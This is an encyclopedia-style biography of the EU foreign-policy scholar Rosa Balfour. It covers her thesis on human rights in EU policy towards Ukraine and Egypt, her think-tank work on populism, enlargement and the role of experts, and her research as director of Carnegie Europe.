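# Rosa Balfour: career, research and public roles

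## Education, doctorate and first book, to 2012

Rosa Balfour is a scholar of European Union (EU) foreign policy. Since 1 April 2020 she has directed Carnegie Europe, the Brussels centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Before that she ran the Europe in the World programme at the European Policy Centre, another Brussels think tank. She then became a senior fellow at the German Marshall Fund of the United States, where she was also acting director of the Europe programme, according to a biography from GEM-STONES, a European doctoral programme. In her doctorate, from 2008, she examined how human rights and democracy became part of the EU's foreign policy, and why the EU then did so little about them.

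Balfour has Italian and British nationality and went to school in Italy. When the Carnegie Endowment appointed her, Eunews, an Italian news site on EU affairs, reported that she had come to Britain for university in the 1990s and had worked on aspects of the First World War at Cambridge. Carnegie's profile *Rosa Balfour* lists a BA and an MA in history from Cambridge, then an MSc in European Studies and a PhD in International Relations from the London School of Economics (LSE). She also worked at the LSE as a professor's assistant.

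Balfour held research jobs in Rome and London before working in Brussels. In 2005 she was a research fellow at the Centro Studi di Politica Internazionale (CeSPI) in Rome. By then she had published *Rethinking the Euro-Mediterranean Political and Security Dialogue* (2004), a paper on the EU's political and security talks with its Mediterranean neighbours, and *Beyond Enlargement* (2005), an article with A. Rotta on the tools of the EU's new policy towards nearby countries.

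### How the EU makes foreign policy

Unlike a state such as France or Egypt, the EU divides its foreign policy between its executive, the European Commission, and its member states. The Commission handles trade, aid and much of the day-to-day work of agreements with other countries. Diplomacy in the narrower sense, such as condemning a rigged election or imposing sanctions, falls under the Common Foreign and Security Policy, which dates from 1993. The member states make these decisions, and usually they must all agree.

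Governments seldom need to cast a formal veto. A proposal passes through committees of national diplomats before it reaches the foreign ministers, and at each stage a diplomat can object and the others can soften the text to keep everyone's agreement. A country with a gas contract, a naval base or a large expatriate community to protect therefore has many chances to object quietly. The number of possible objectors more than doubled over the period Balfour studied, as the EU grew from twelve members in 1993 to twenty-seven by the time she finished her thesis. The Lisbon Treaty of 2009 gave the EU's foreign policy chief a diplomatic service, the European External Action Service, which began work in 2011, but it largely kept the requirement of unanimity.

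The EU launched the European Neighbourhood Policy in 2004, when ten countries joined and its border reached Ukraine. The EU offered nearby countries money, access to its market and closer political ties in return for reforms, including on democracy, human rights and the rule of law. It negotiated these reforms with each neighbour in an Action Plan. The policy did not offer membership. Romano Prodi, then president of the Commission, described the idea as sharing everything with the neighbours except the institutions.

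That limit mattered much more to Ukraine than to Egypt, which could not join anyway because it is not a European country. It also deprived the EU of its strongest means of influence. Balfour pointed out in *UN Declaration of Human Rights at 60* (2008) that enlargement had played a special part in developing the EU's human rights tools, because the EU could set conditions that a country had to meet before it became a candidate. The EU used similar language with Ukraine and Egypt but had less to offer them. Ukraine's Action Plan dates from February 2005. Egypt signed an Association Agreement, a broad treaty on trade and political cooperation, in 2001. The agreement entered into force in 2004 and the Action Plan followed in 2007, according to a European Parliament resolution (2020).

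### The thesis

Balfour (2008), in *Human rights and democracy in EU foreign policy*, examined the part these two principles had played in EU policy towards Ukraine and Egypt since the end of the Cold War. She criticised the view that dominated the academic literature at the time, which held that the EU promotes human rights because it is a unique kind of actor, neither a state nor an ordinary international organisation, and that its conduct abroad follows from what it is. The political scientist Ian Manners gave this idea its best-known label, "normative power", in 2002. EU officials liked the idea too. According to FRAME (2021), an EU-funded research project on human rights, the EU has presented itself in this way since the Cold War, with human rights and democracy as pillars of its identity.

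Gropas (2006) gave a less lofty version in *Human Rights and Foreign Policy*, where she sees such policies as expressing values that the member states share. She argues that the policies developed despite many shortcomings, largely because "institutions matter", in that common bodies made common positions possible.

Balfour's central term, the "logic of diversity", goes back to Stanley Hoffmann, a Harvard political scientist who used it in the 1960s to explain why European integration had worked for trade but stalled wherever governments thought their vital interests were at stake. Balfour uses it to argue that differences of interest and outlook among the member states explain what the EU does abroad better than its common institutions do. Unusually, she applies it to movement as well as paralysis. In her account, diversity supplied both the "push" that brought human rights into foreign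 policy and the "brakes" on putting them into practice.

Human rights rose up the EU's agenda because particular member states pushed for them and sometimes persuaded more reluctant partners, which Balfour calls "policy entrepreneurship". Some of this was calculation, and some came from a belief that such principles were a legitimate part of foreign policy. Once the EU had adopted rules and procedures on the subject, doing nothing also became harder to justify, because a diplomat who wanted the EU to speak up about a jailed journalist, for example, could point to a text that every government had signed. The EU adopted many such rules in the period Balfour studied. In 1989 the fourth Lomé Convention, with mostly former colonies in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific, became the first multilateral development agreement to include political conditions, and ten years later the EU adopted regulations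 to support democracy and human rights abroad.

Balfour found that EU action mostly stopped at declarations, and she mainly blames bargaining between governments. The governments had conflicting interests, and they also disagreed about whether pressing for human rights was sensible at all. Two governments might both want a stable Egypt, for example, but one might think that criticising its president would help in the long run while the other expected it to cause chaos. A concession on trade or energy would not settle that kind of disagreement, which is why Balfour insists that the bargaining involves ideas as well as material interests.

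It also leads to her least obvious finding, that human rights grew in EU policy alongside the EU's other business with a country. Many scholars had described a contest in which security or commerce overrides principle, which would suggest the opposite. Balfour found that the member states coordinated more closely on human rights while they also deepened their engagement with Ukraine and Egypt on key interests, so the dilemma between "principles and interests" became more acute. Protesting to a country with which the EU has few ties risks little and changes little, but each new abuse by a partner in energy, migration control and counter-terrorism forces a choice, and a treaty that mentions human rights makes that choice harder to avoid.

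An explanation that covers both action and inaction risks covering everything, since in a union of twenty-seven governments some will nearly always want to act and others will resist. To be useful, the logic of diversity has to explain when the governments that want to act prevail. Her answer, persuasion by committed governments and the growing disadvantage of staying silent, identifies the right factors but is closer to a list of things to look for than to a prediction.

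### Ukraine and Egypt

The book version of the thesis, *Human Rights and Democracy in EU Foreign Policy* (2011), again uses Ukraine and Egypt as its case studies.

Georgiy Gongadze, a Ukrainian journalist who had criticised President Leonid Kuchma, disappeared in Kyiv on 16 September 2000. His headless body was found that autumn. Secret recordings then surfaced that appeared to link Kuchma to the crime, which he denied. On the third anniversary of the disappearance, the Council of the European Union (2003) issued a press release in which the EU expressed concern at the lack of progress in the investigation, and at attacks on other journalists and violent deaths among them. No sanctions followed. This was policy by declaration, in a text that every government could sign because it committed them to nothing.

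A year later the EU did more. In the presidential election of 2004, Kuchma's camp tried to install its own candidate through what Way (2005), in *Ukraine's Orange Revolution*, calls "an unprecedented campaign of blatant election fraud". Huge crowds filled the centre of Kyiv. The EU's foreign policy chief, Javier Solana, went there to mediate with the presidents of Poland and Lithuania, and a rerun of the vote brought the opposition to power. Poland and Lithuania had joined the EU only that May, and they cared more about Ukraine than members such as Portugal did. Their mediation is a clear example of policy entrepreneurship. Within weeks, however, the EU grew more cautious. Kyiv's new leaders wanted a promise of membership, but the member states could not agree to give one. In February 2005 Ukraine got the Action Plan that officials had drafted while Kuchma was still in office, with some additions.

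Those pressing for reform had far fewer opportunities in Egypt. President Hosni Mubarak allowed rival candidates to stand against him for the first time in September 2005 and took almost 89 per cent of the official vote. The runner-up, Ayman Nour, was in prison by the end of the year, serving a five-year sentence for forging signatures on his party's registration papers. In that autumn's parliamentary elections, candidates of the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, won 88 seats despite police interference. European governments that already doubted they should press Mubarak could now argue that freer elections would bring Islamists to power.

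The EU agreed its Action Plan with Egypt in 2007, while Nour was still in prison. The two sides then cooperated more closely and expanded their formal arrangements for discussing human rights, as one would expect from Balfour's argument. But their joint subcommittee on political matters, human rights and democracy met rarely. Its sixth meeting, the latest the European Parliament listed in 2020, took place in June 2019, twelve years after the Action Plan.

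### The book and the debate around it

Routledge published *Human Rights and Democracy in EU Foreign Policy* in hardback on 21 December 2011, with 2012 as its official year, and in paperback in 2014. Egyptians had overthrown Mubarak between the thesis and the book, and the publisher's abstract refers to the Arab uprisings and what they revealed about the EU's image of itself. It also uses the phrase "double standards", which is blunter than any in the thesis abstract. The book covers about twenty years of policy, including the EU's response to the uprisings, but keeps the research question from 2008, the gap between words and deeds.

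For years governments had justified their caution towards Mubarak by the need for stability, but the uprising in early 2011 ended that stability in eighteen days. In hindsight, the cautious governments seem to have misjudged their own interests, which fits Balfour's point that much of the disagreement was over what would work. Hassib and Kaunert (2025), two political scientists who studied the EU's conduct in Egypt between 2011 and 2013, describe European hesitation to back reform fully during the uprising. The EU then revised its neighbourhood policy around the slogan "deep democracy", and later worked with a government led by the Muslim Brotherhood even as that government became less democratic.

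Two journals in the field reviewed the 147-page book. Donnelly (2013) gave it a single page in the *Journal of Common Market Studies*, and the *European Foreign Affairs Review* published a review in its eighteenth volume. Later research on the same subject is a better check on the book's argument. In *EU–Egypt cooperation on democratisation pre-2011*, Hassib and Kaunert conclude that diplomatic dialogue and financial aid achieved little in Egypt before 2011, and they attribute the tension between security and principle to conflicting priorities among the member states. This is close to Balfour's diagnosis. They reached it independently, nearly two decades after her thesis, although Egypt was one of the two countries she had chosen to study.

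It is less clear how far the argument applies beyond Ukraine and Egypt. Case studies are good for following a decision from the inside, including who proposed a statement, who objected and what changed in the draft. If the same bargaining turns up in two cases as different as these, it is probably not peculiar to either. But two such different cases cannot show why the EU did more in Kyiv than in Cairo. Ukraine is in Europe, could hope for membership and had new EU members as advocates, while Egypt had none of these advantages and had a powerful patron in Washington. Any of these differences could be the reason.

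A study of many countries can get further on that question. Kreutz (2014), in *Why the EU's commitment to preventing human rights abuses abroad is more…*, used data on EU foreign policy actions from 1989 to 2008, almost exactly Balfour's period, and found that the EU was more likely to intervene where atrocities occurred. The effect depended heavily on geography. The EU reacted most to abuses in European countries outside its borders, then to those in sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia. North Africa's absence from the top three is consistent with Balfour's two cases, but the comparison is rough because Kreutz studied responses to atrocities, not to rigged elections or jailed candidates. His correlation also cannot show whether distant abuses get less attention because governments disagree about them or because no government cares enough to push. Balfour's explanation requires disagreement to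 be the usual reason, and only evidence from inside the negotiations can settle whether it is.

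## Work at the European Policy Centre and the German Marshall Fund, to 2020

Balfour left CeSPI in Rome for the European Policy Centre (EPC) in 2007, a year before she completed her doctorate, according to a contributor note for Balfour, Carta and Raik's *The European External Action Service and National Foreign Ministries* (2015). She later headed its Europe in the World programme, first as a senior policy analyst and then as a director, but her published biographies don't date either step. She left in mid-May 2015 but stayed on as a senior adviser. In June she became a senior fellow in the Brussels office of the German Marshall Fund of the United States (GMF), an American organisation that promotes cooperation between the United States and Europe. She was also acting director of the GMF's Europe programme for a time, according to GEM-STONES and the Belgrade Security Forum, which give no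 dates. By early 2020, Eunews described her only as a senior fellow.

Her thesis had explained EU foreign policy by what national governments wanted and where they disagreed. In Brussels she wrote increasingly about why they wanted it, and so about foreign ministries, national parliaments and eventually party politics.

### Diplomats and the Balkans

Balfour's EPC brief of December 2008 stayed close to the thesis and considered whether the EU was justified in portraying itself as a "unique" champion of human rights. Her point about enlargement gives a reason for doubt, because tools that depended on the offer of membership relied more on a bargain with would-be members than on anything unusual in the EU's character.

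The European External Action Service was then a test of whether a common institution could change national habits. The service recruits from the Commission, the secretariat of the Council and the member states' diplomatic corps, which were meant to supply at least a third of its policy-level staff. A Dutch or Slovenian diplomat could work for the EU for a few years and then go home.

In *The European External Action Service and national diplomacies* (2013), published by the European Policy Centre, Balfour and Raik studied how the new service was changing diplomacy in Brussels and in national capitals. The study has separate chapters on countries including France, the United Kingdom, Greece and the Czech Republic. Balfour and Raik found that governments still prized their sovereignty in foreign affairs but that cooperation was becoming a habit. They were more critical of the practical arrangements,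 writing in *Learning to dance to the same tune?*, a commentary on the same research, that the service and the national diplomacies had yet to agree on a division of labour.

In the 2015 book, Balfour and a larger group of researchers from across Europe returned to the question, examining how the ministries influenced the new service and how it influenced them. They drew on rival theories. In one, national institutions gradually reorganise themselves around the EU, and officials who work together come to share an outlook. In the other, governments cooperate while it suits them and keep control throughout. The finding from 2013 is compatible with either, because governments can make a habit of consulting their partners without giving up much. If a government gave up something it wanted because of that habit, that would be much better evidence that the service had changed anything.

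National politics is most visible in enlargement, because every member state has to agree before a candidate can move to the next stage. Croatia joined in July 2013, and progress for the other Balkan countries then slowed. In *EU member states and enlargement towards the Balkans* (2015), Balfour and Stratulat asked whether national governments had taken control of the process from the Commission, a shift they call "nationalisation". Researchers covering 17 member states used a common set of questions and held about 20 to 30 interviews for each country, with officials, members of parliament, business people, journalists and civil society groups. They also used opinion polls and figures on trade, investment and asylum claims.

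Governments had broadly taken greater control of enlargement. They had added checkpoints at which they could hold a candidate back, and their ministers often overruled or ignored the Commission's opinion. The German Bundestag had begun to make its own assessments of Serbia and Albania. Spain's refusal to recognise Kosovo owed much to separatism in Catalonia and the Basque Country, and the dispute over immigration in Britain had weakened a government that still supported enlargement in principle. Surprisingly, public opinion did not seem to dominate official positions, and in several countries the political elite was far keener on enlargement than voters were. Governments did not show more leadership as they gained control. Germany had by far the most influence, and most other governments seemed rather indifferent.

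Balfour and Stratulat worried most about the effect on the candidate countries. A Balkan government takes on corrupt judges or party patronage partly because it expects a reward from the EU. If a member state can withhold that reward over an unrelated dispute, as Greece did with Macedonia over its name, the reforms become harder to justify at home. Their evidence for this danger is better than their evidence that such blockages had become more frequent. Interviews are good for learning how officials explain a position, but people who work on a stalled policy may remember a smoother past. They concede that governments had always controlled enlargement and that Italy had once held up Slovenia. A count of blocked decisions since the 1990s would have tested their claim more directly.

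### *Europe's troublemakers*

In February 2016 the EPC published a report on the populist parties that many people in Brussels blamed for this intrusion of domestic politics. *Europe's troublemakers* (Balfour, Emmanouilidis and colleagues, 2016) examined whether these parties were changing Europe's foreign policy. Balfour was the rapporteur for a group of eleven specialists, who met four times between March and December 2015. During those months Greece came close to leaving the euro and more than a million refugees and migrants reached Europe.

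The group took its definition of populism from one of its members, the political scientist Cas Mudde. He argues that populists divide society into a pure people and a corrupt elite, and hold that politics should express the people's general will. The definition covers the left as well as the right. An annex sets out the positions of 22 parties in 16 countries, based on their official manifestos. The parties include France's Front National, the UK Independence Party (UKIP), Podemos in Spain and Syriza in Greece, as well as ruling parties such as Hungary's Fidesz and Poland's Law and Justice. The authors examined what populists said, what they did and what difference it made in four fields: European integration, foreign and security policy, trade and migration. They relied on expert judgement about many examples rather than a systematic comparison.

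By the end of 2015 the populist leaders Viktor Orbán, Alexis Tsipras and Beata Szydło all sat in the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet, and Timo Soini of the Finns Party was Finland's foreign minister. Yet the group found that populists in coalition governments had generally gone along with mainstream foreign policy. Tsipras's Syriza won the Greek election of January 2015 on a promise to end years of outside control over the country's finances, but that summer it accepted a new bailout with more or less the conditions it had opposed. The Finns Party had campaigned against such bailouts, but the coalition it belonged to approved this one.

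Populist parties were more effective when they applied pressure from outside government, though they influenced debate more than decisions. Under pressure from the anti-immigration politician Geert Wilders, the Dutch prime minister Mark Rutte promised in 2012 not to back a third Greek bailout, but he backed it in 2015. In Germany, 63 members of Angela Merkel's parliamentary group voted against the package after Alternative for Germany had argued against it for months, but it still passed with 453 votes. Tabloids and social media also spread populist language into ordinary debate. In the European Parliament, the parties gained money, publicity and some power to obstruct. In 2015 they contributed to the nearly 900 amendments that helped delay a vote on the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, a proposed trade deal with the United States.

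The gap between rhetoric and policy was widest on Russia. The Front National admitted to a €9 million loan from a Russian bank, and several far-right parties sent observers to the referendum that Russia staged in Crimea. The EU still maintained its sanctions, even with Orbán and Tsipras taking part in the decisions. The authors suggest that Marine Le Pen may even have contributed to the sanctions, because President François Hollande moved closer to Germany's position to distinguish himself from her.

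On migration and aid, the populists came closer to getting what they wanted. Finland's coalition cut its development aid budget by 43 per cent, as the Finns Party had promised its voters. The French government proposed taking French citizenship from dual nationals suspected of jihadist terrorism, an idea Le Pen had put forward earlier. Mainstream politicians took or supported both decisions. The group thought populist parties influenced policy mainly in this way, by making a position respectable or frightening competitors into adopting it, which they could do without winning office.

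However, mainstream parties may already have been moving that way. The paper acknowledges that centre-right governments had hardened their line on immigration since the 2000s, with or without populist pressure. Finland was also cutting its whole budget. The paper reports that populist radical-right parties were largely absent from about a third of member states, including Portugal and Ireland, and it would have helped to check whether asylum and aid policy hardened there too. The paper is also inconsistent about Slovakia. It presents the prime minister, Robert Fico, as a mainstream politician who took up Orbán's rhetoric, but its annex lists his party, Smer, among the populists. If Smer belongs in the annex, one of the main examples of populist ideas spreading to the mainstream instead shows agreement between two populists.

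The group concluded that populists had so far shown "limited transformative power". That looked too mild within months, after Dutch voters rejected the EU's agreement with Ukraine in April 2016 and Britain voted to leave the EU in June. The group had discussed both referendums beforehand and had credited UKIP with a real effect on British policy, but it treated Britain as unusual because Euroscepticism ran so deep in its two main parties. Balfour's emphasis was quite different in *The (Resistable) Rise of Populism in Europe* (2017), where she wrote that in 2016 populist parties seemed, for the first time since the Second World War, to be determining key decisions about European cooperation. The group's earlier method, adding up policy outcomes to the end of 2015, was always likely to understate influence that works slowly, through other parties.

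Chryssogelos (2021), in *Is there a populist foreign policy?*, calls it misleading to see populists in general as a threat to the liberal international order, because they differ so much in ideology and in their attitudes to the alliance with the United States. The 2016 annex also shows such differences. Law and Justice wanted closer ties with Washington and a larger NATO, while the Front National wanted to leave NATO's integrated command and ally with Russia. But parties that agree on so little can still each block a common decision, which may be the more serious problem in an EU that needs unanimity. Balfour returned to this problem at Carnegie, with a narrower focus on the radical right.

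Her group advised mainstream politicians to stop trying to "outpopulise" their rivals, since voters may prefer actual populists to imitators. It also urged pro-Europeans to admit that "more Europe" no longer convinces anyone as an answer to everything. The group called for public debate on foreign policy, including whether trade deals lead to job losses.

### Experts and their access to power

Shortly before the Brexit referendum, the British minister Michael Gove said on television that people had "had enough of experts". In *What Are Think Tanks For?*, an essay for LSE IDEAS, the LSE's foreign policy think tank, Balfour (2017) took this complaint more seriously than most of the experts it was aimed at.

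Her explanation is partly political. As decisions moved from national parliaments to the EU and other international bodies, and governments left more questions to specialists, voters heard that there was no alternative to policies they had never chosen, and expertise came to look like a way of avoiding debate. She also blames the experts. They had specialised so narrowly that they missed broad changes in society, they talked mostly to one another, and hardly any of them foresaw the upsets of 2016.

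Think-tank analysts also need access to officials, first to find out what is going on and then to influence it. Officials can withdraw that access, so an analyst who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften any criticism. Balfour cites Jeremy Shapiro, a former adviser at the US State Department, who wrote that governments sometimes use closed-door meetings to trade access for public approval of their policies. Falling public funding in Europe since the recession added to the pressure on analysts, as did competition from consultancies and law firms that were moving into policy analysis.

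Most of her remedies concerned the think tanks themselves. She argued that they should be open about their funding and motives, and draw on enough sources that they did not depend on any single funder, however well-meaning. She also wanted them to promote people other than the white, Western, middle-aged men who held nearly all the senior posts, and to stop relying on badly paid interns. They should do research jointly with people outside the usual circle, such as local leaders and activists, from the start, rather than just present it to them at the end. She was wary of the race to publish opinion pieces, which takes time from research. She still thought policymakers should remain the main audience.

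Finland's foreign ministry and the Open Society Foundations, the grant-making network founded by George Soros, paid for Balfour's project *Europe's troublemakers*. Soini became foreign minister in May 2015, between the group's first and last meetings, so the ministry was then funding a study of its own minister's party. The European Policy Centre's *The impact of populism on Europe's external relations* lists a Finnish foreign ministry official among the group's members, along with Heather Grabbe, who directed Open Society's policy institute in Brussels and co-wrote the report. The Open Society Foundations also helped pay for the Balkan paper, and Grabbe wrote in her foreword that they had long supported enlargement.

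None of this seems to have stopped the group from criticising Finland. The report ties the Finns Party to the aid cut and describes the party's broken promise on Greece. It names both funders, and the European Policy Centre had György Schöpflin, a Fidesz member of the European Parliament, comment on it at the launch. Readers who know who paid can allow for bias in the answers, but they cannot easily tell which questions were never asked. For example, a project on whether the EU should enlarge at all would probably have needed a different sponsor.

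A think tank's dependence on access is harder to reduce than its dependence on any one funder. It can look for more funders, but there is only one Commission and one foreign ministry per country, and outreach to schools or activists cannot replace them as sources. Balfour also asks that proposals be realistic enough for decision-makers to carry out. This is sensible advice for anyone who wants to be useful, but it discourages criticism that starts by rejecting what decision-makers consider realistic. She recognises the tension, calling the balance an "ethical tightrope", but with almost no formal rules in place, she leaves individuals to maintain it. This is the weakest part of the essay, because she has just explained why they have good reasons not to. She returned to the role of think tanks in a keynote speech in 2026.

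### Brexit and the Vienna fellowship

In 2018 and 2019, while still at the GMF, Balfour held a fellowship in the Europe's Futures programme of the Institute for Human Sciences in Vienna, according to Eunews. By then the nationalist League and the Five Star Movement, both among the 22 parties in the 2016 annex, had governed Italy together for over a year. Her interest had shifted from populists' effect on foreign policy towards what had gone wrong with the parties they were replacing.

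That is the subject of *Brexit Beyond Britain*, an essay she wrote for the magazine The American Interest in September 2019. Balfour saw Brexit as part of a loss of faith in representative democracy that was also visible elsewhere in Europe, while most commentators treated it as a British affair. She argued that mass parties had once connected voters to the state and kept extremists at the margins, even in the violent 1970s in Italy and Germany, but had since lost their members and their hold on voters. None of the parties that ran Italy during the Cold War still existed, and both of France's old governing camps had lost the 2017 presidential election. Politicians such as Nigel Farage and Orbán could then claim to speak for the people directly, bypassing parliament.

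She concedes more to the populists here than the 2016 group did. She writes that supporters of integration, herself included, had not appreciated its effect on national democracy, and calls the charge that Brussels had taken powers from the nation "not unfounded". But she argues that national governments still made the decisions together, so the superstate Brexiteers wanted to escape had never existed. She extends her earlier argument about the member states to blame, since voters are unsure whom to punish when governments decide jointly in Brussels and then complain about Brussels at home.

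Some of the essay's forecasts were too pessimistic. She expected Britain to leave without a deal on 31 October 2019 and probably to lose Scotland eventually. Britain left with a withdrawal agreement on 31 January 2020, and Scotland is still part of the United Kingdom. In *Brexit, the Democratic Question in Europe, and the Future of the EU* (Balfour, 2019), a longer paper for the GMF published in December 2019, she predicted that Europe would fragment further, partly because of Brexit. No other member state has left since. Her warning about "Remain Euroskeptics", who would rather undermine the EU from inside than leave it, has proved more accurate. Le Pen and Italy's League both dropped their plans to abandon the euro, and Orbán kept using Hungary's veto against common decisions on Russia and Ukraine.

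## Directing Carnegie Europe from 2020: democracy, the Global South and the radical right

Balfour became director of Carnegie Europe on 1 April 2020, while much of Europe was in its first pandemic lockdown. Her predecessor, Tomáš Valášek, had been Slovakia's ambassador to NATO before taking the post in April 2017. The centre works through publications, seminars and private consultations on Europe's role in the world, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie Europe Announces New Director* (2017). When Eunews reported Balfour's appointment, the Carnegie network also had offices in Washington, Beijing, Moscow, New Delhi and Beirut, but the Russian authorities closed the Moscow office in 2022.

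As director, Balfour leads the centre, does her own research, edits joint studies, chairs public debates and writes for newspapers. Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy, so what she and her colleagues publish represents their own views. Outside Carnegie she is an associate fellow at LSE IDEAS and an adviser to Women in International Security Brussels, according to the Carnegie Endowment. She has been an honorary patron of UACES, the University Association for Contemporary European Studies, since 2021, and joined the scientific advisory council of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs in 2024.

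In her opening statement, *New Carnegie Europe Director Spotlight* (2020), Balfour wrote that the pandemic could make the EU irrelevant in the world or push it into changes that would help Europeans and international cooperation. She feared that governments would stay divided over how to rescue the economy, as they had been over the euro for a decade, and that some leaders would use the emergency to gather power. Two days before the statement, Hungary's parliament had allowed Viktor Orbán to rule by decree with no end date. She was too gloomy about the economy, since in July 2020 the governments agreed on a €750 billion recovery fund paid for by joint borrowing, which several of them had long resisted. She also expected some populists to lose their jobs through sheer incompetence. Donald Trump lost the American election that November but returned to office in January 2025.

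### Europe's values and its reputation abroad

In 2019 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for "a project of European civilization". The Commission that took office that December had a member responsible for "Promoting our European Way of Life", whose duties included migration and asylum. In *Against a European Civilization*, Balfour (2021) considered such language a mistake.

Balfour objects partly because appeals to civilisation misdescribe the EU. Governments built it to keep the peace and manage common business, and in her view people support or oppose it because of what it does, such as whether it protects workers or frees markets. Such appeals also imply that Europeans from ethnic and religious minorities belong less than others do. Kundnani had started this debate two months earlier in *What does it mean to be "pro-European" today?* (2021), warning that whiteness might become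 more central to European identity.

She also objects on foreign policy grounds, because European leaders who call human rights "European values" make it easier for governments such as China's and Russia's to dismiss them as foreign. China has long used the idea of "Asian values" to deflect criticism of its human rights record, and Vladimir Putin contrasts Russia's traditional values with a liberal West he portrays as decadent. Balfour writes that "there is no copyright on ideas" and points out that people outside Europe have often taken these ones up for themselves, as slaves in the French colony of Saint-Domingue did in 1791 when they began the revolution that led to an independent Haiti in 1804. She wanted the EU to present its values as open to everyone and to face its colonial past, including the fact that European integration advanced while the member states were losing their empires.

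The essay relies on speeches and history, and contains no evidence that people outside the EU think less of it because its leaders talk about civilisation. It also overstates the case against Poland, which Balfour grouped with Hungary among countries that "can no longer be called democracies". Poland's ruling Law and Justice party lost its majority in the October 2023 election and left office.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America declined to condemn the invasion or to support sanctions. In *The Southern Mirror*, Balfour, Bomassi and Martinelli (2022) collected evidence on how people in Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Niger, the Philippines, Venezuela and Zimbabwe see Europe. Most earlier research was on larger powers or the EU's neighbours.

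Opinion polls commissioned by the EU had tended to ask foreigners about the EU's picture of itself. A Filipino student who is asked whether the EU is a model of regional integration may well say yes without having thought about it before. The researchers therefore asked open questions about trade, security, values, climate, the digital economy, migration and the pandemic, and invited people to compare Europe with the United States, China and Russia. They spoke to officials, opposition figures, business people, academics, students and local leaders.

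People did not see Europe as a setter of global rules, and they said almost nothing about its digital economy or its example of regional integration, though Brussels is proud of all three. The editors admit that this contradicted some of their hypotheses. People criticized Europe for its treatment of migrants and refugees and its failure to support democracy effectively. In the Philippines, civil society groups complained that the EU had grown closer to the government at the expense of human rights. In Indonesia, people suspected that the EU's environmental standards were a cover for economic interests.

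The Brazilian chapter, by the political scientist Oliver Stuenkel, looks beyond the government's rhetoric. President Jair Bolsonaro had quarrelled with Macron in 2019 over fires in the Amazon, and his foreign minister attacked the EU in extravagant terms, but almost none of Stuenkel's interviewees shared the minister's view. Generals and serving diplomats mostly thought the quarrel was bad for Brazil. Many interviewees knew the EU only slightly, and several believed that Germany and France held a veto over its strategic decisions.

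These interviews support Balfour's complaint about double standards better than her complaint about civilisational language, since people objected mainly to what Europe did. They also make the idea of universal values harder to apply. Opposition to LGBTQ rights crossed the usual political divide in Venezuela and was widespread in Niger, so the EU cannot assume that a society agrees with it when the government does not. A few dozen conversations with mostly well-connected people cannot show how widespread any of these views are. The Open Society European Policy Institute supported the project, and Martinelli had co-led it there, so the close attention to human rights and civil society is unsurprising.

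### Democracy at home and abroad

Balfour's thesis had described an EU whose members disagreed about promoting democracy abroad but could mostly take it for granted at home, which they could no longer do by the 2020s. In *Europe's Contested Democracy and Its Impact on the EU's Democracy Support Policies*, a paper for the EU-funded research project SHAPEDEM-EU, Balfour (2024) asked how this change affected the EU's neighbours.

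She cites figures from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that monitors democracy. Poland, Slovenia and Hungary were among the countries in the world whose democracy declined most between 2010 and 2020. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre, downgraded Hungary, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia between 2007 and 2017 from liberal democracies to electoral ones, where voters can still choose a government but have weaker protection against it. (This is a milder verdict on Poland than her own in 2021.)

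Balfour describes three ways the decline affects foreign policy. In the first, which is indirect, mainstream parties copy the radical right on immigration, as her 2016 group had found, and governments then want neighbouring countries to stop migrants. For a decade after the Arab uprisings, Tunisia received more EU democracy support than any other country in its region. In 2023, after President Kais Saied had dismantled much of the country's new democracy, the EU made a deal with him on migration. A government that controls departures can then make demands of the EU, which Balfour calls "reverse conditionality".

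The second is obstruction. Hungary repeatedly vetoed human rights statements and any document containing the words "international migration". The commissioner for enlargement and the neighbourhood, Olivér Várhelyi, was also Hungarian. Balfour accuses him of putting migration control above everything else and of diverting money from independent civil society groups. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Várhelyi announced a freeze on aid to the Palestinians, and the Commission contradicted him within hours. The third is damage to the EU's reputation, because a union that tolerates attacks on courts and journalists at home is less convincing when it lectures others.

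The obstruction is the easiest of these effects to document. The effect through migration policy is probably larger but harder to attribute. The EU's first big deal of this kind, with Turkey in 2016, followed the refugee arrivals of 2015. Its main champion, Angela Merkel, might have wanted it even without pressure from the radical right. Balfour concedes that it is "debatable" how far any of this departs from older practice. She also concedes that member states blocked common policies long before their democracies weakened, and her own research on Egypt is good evidence of this.

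She also asks why democracy support has survived at all. She credits partly the policy entrepreneurship she had described in her thesis, which also led to the EU's human rights sanctions regime of 2020. It also suits governments to leave democracy support to Brussels while they pursue their own business with autocrats. Funding earmarked for civil society, good governance and human rights has stayed below 10 per cent of the EU's external assistance, while spending on security and migration control has risen much faster.

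*European Democracy Support Annual Review 2024* (Youngs, Brudzińska and colleagues, 2025) found that elections in 2024 made the EU more worried about its own democracies, and that it concentrated on protecting them at the expense of supporting democracy elsewhere. People who care a great deal about democracy can therefore neglect it abroad, as can those who contest it.

### Charting the radical right

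In 2016, Balfour's group had studied left-wing and right-wing populists together. At Carnegie, she and Stefan Lehne, a former Austrian diplomat, narrowed the subject to the radical right. They explain in *Europe Challenged* (2024) that the radical right has a more distinct ideology than populism. Unlike the extreme right, radical-right parties accept elections, but they challenge other parts of liberal democracy. Anti-establishment parties of all kinds won 32 per cent of the European vote in 2021, up from 12 per cent in the early 1990s, and radical-right parties made up about half of that share.

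In April 2024, two months before the European Parliament elections, Balfour and Lehne published *Charting the Radical Right's Influence on EU Foreign Policy*, a collection they edited. It draws on interviews with officials and diplomats and an analysis of the policies of fourteen parties across the EU, according to a preview by Carnegie Europe (2024). The editors chose radical-right parties with enough domestic influence to shape their countries' foreign policies, as Al Shmaly and Bagherini explain in an interactive map that compares the parties issue by issue. This criterion favours parties in government or close to it, such as Hungary's Fidesz and Giorgia Meloni's Brothers of Italy.

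Most of the parties no longer wanted to leave the EU, like the "Remain Euroskeptics" Balfour had warned about in 2019. They wanted weaker common institutions and more power for national governments. Balfour and Lehne thought that gains in June could particularly affect policy on migration, climate and the rule of law. The radical right already influenced migration policy, and it did not need to win a vote in Brussels if the centre-right had changed its mind.

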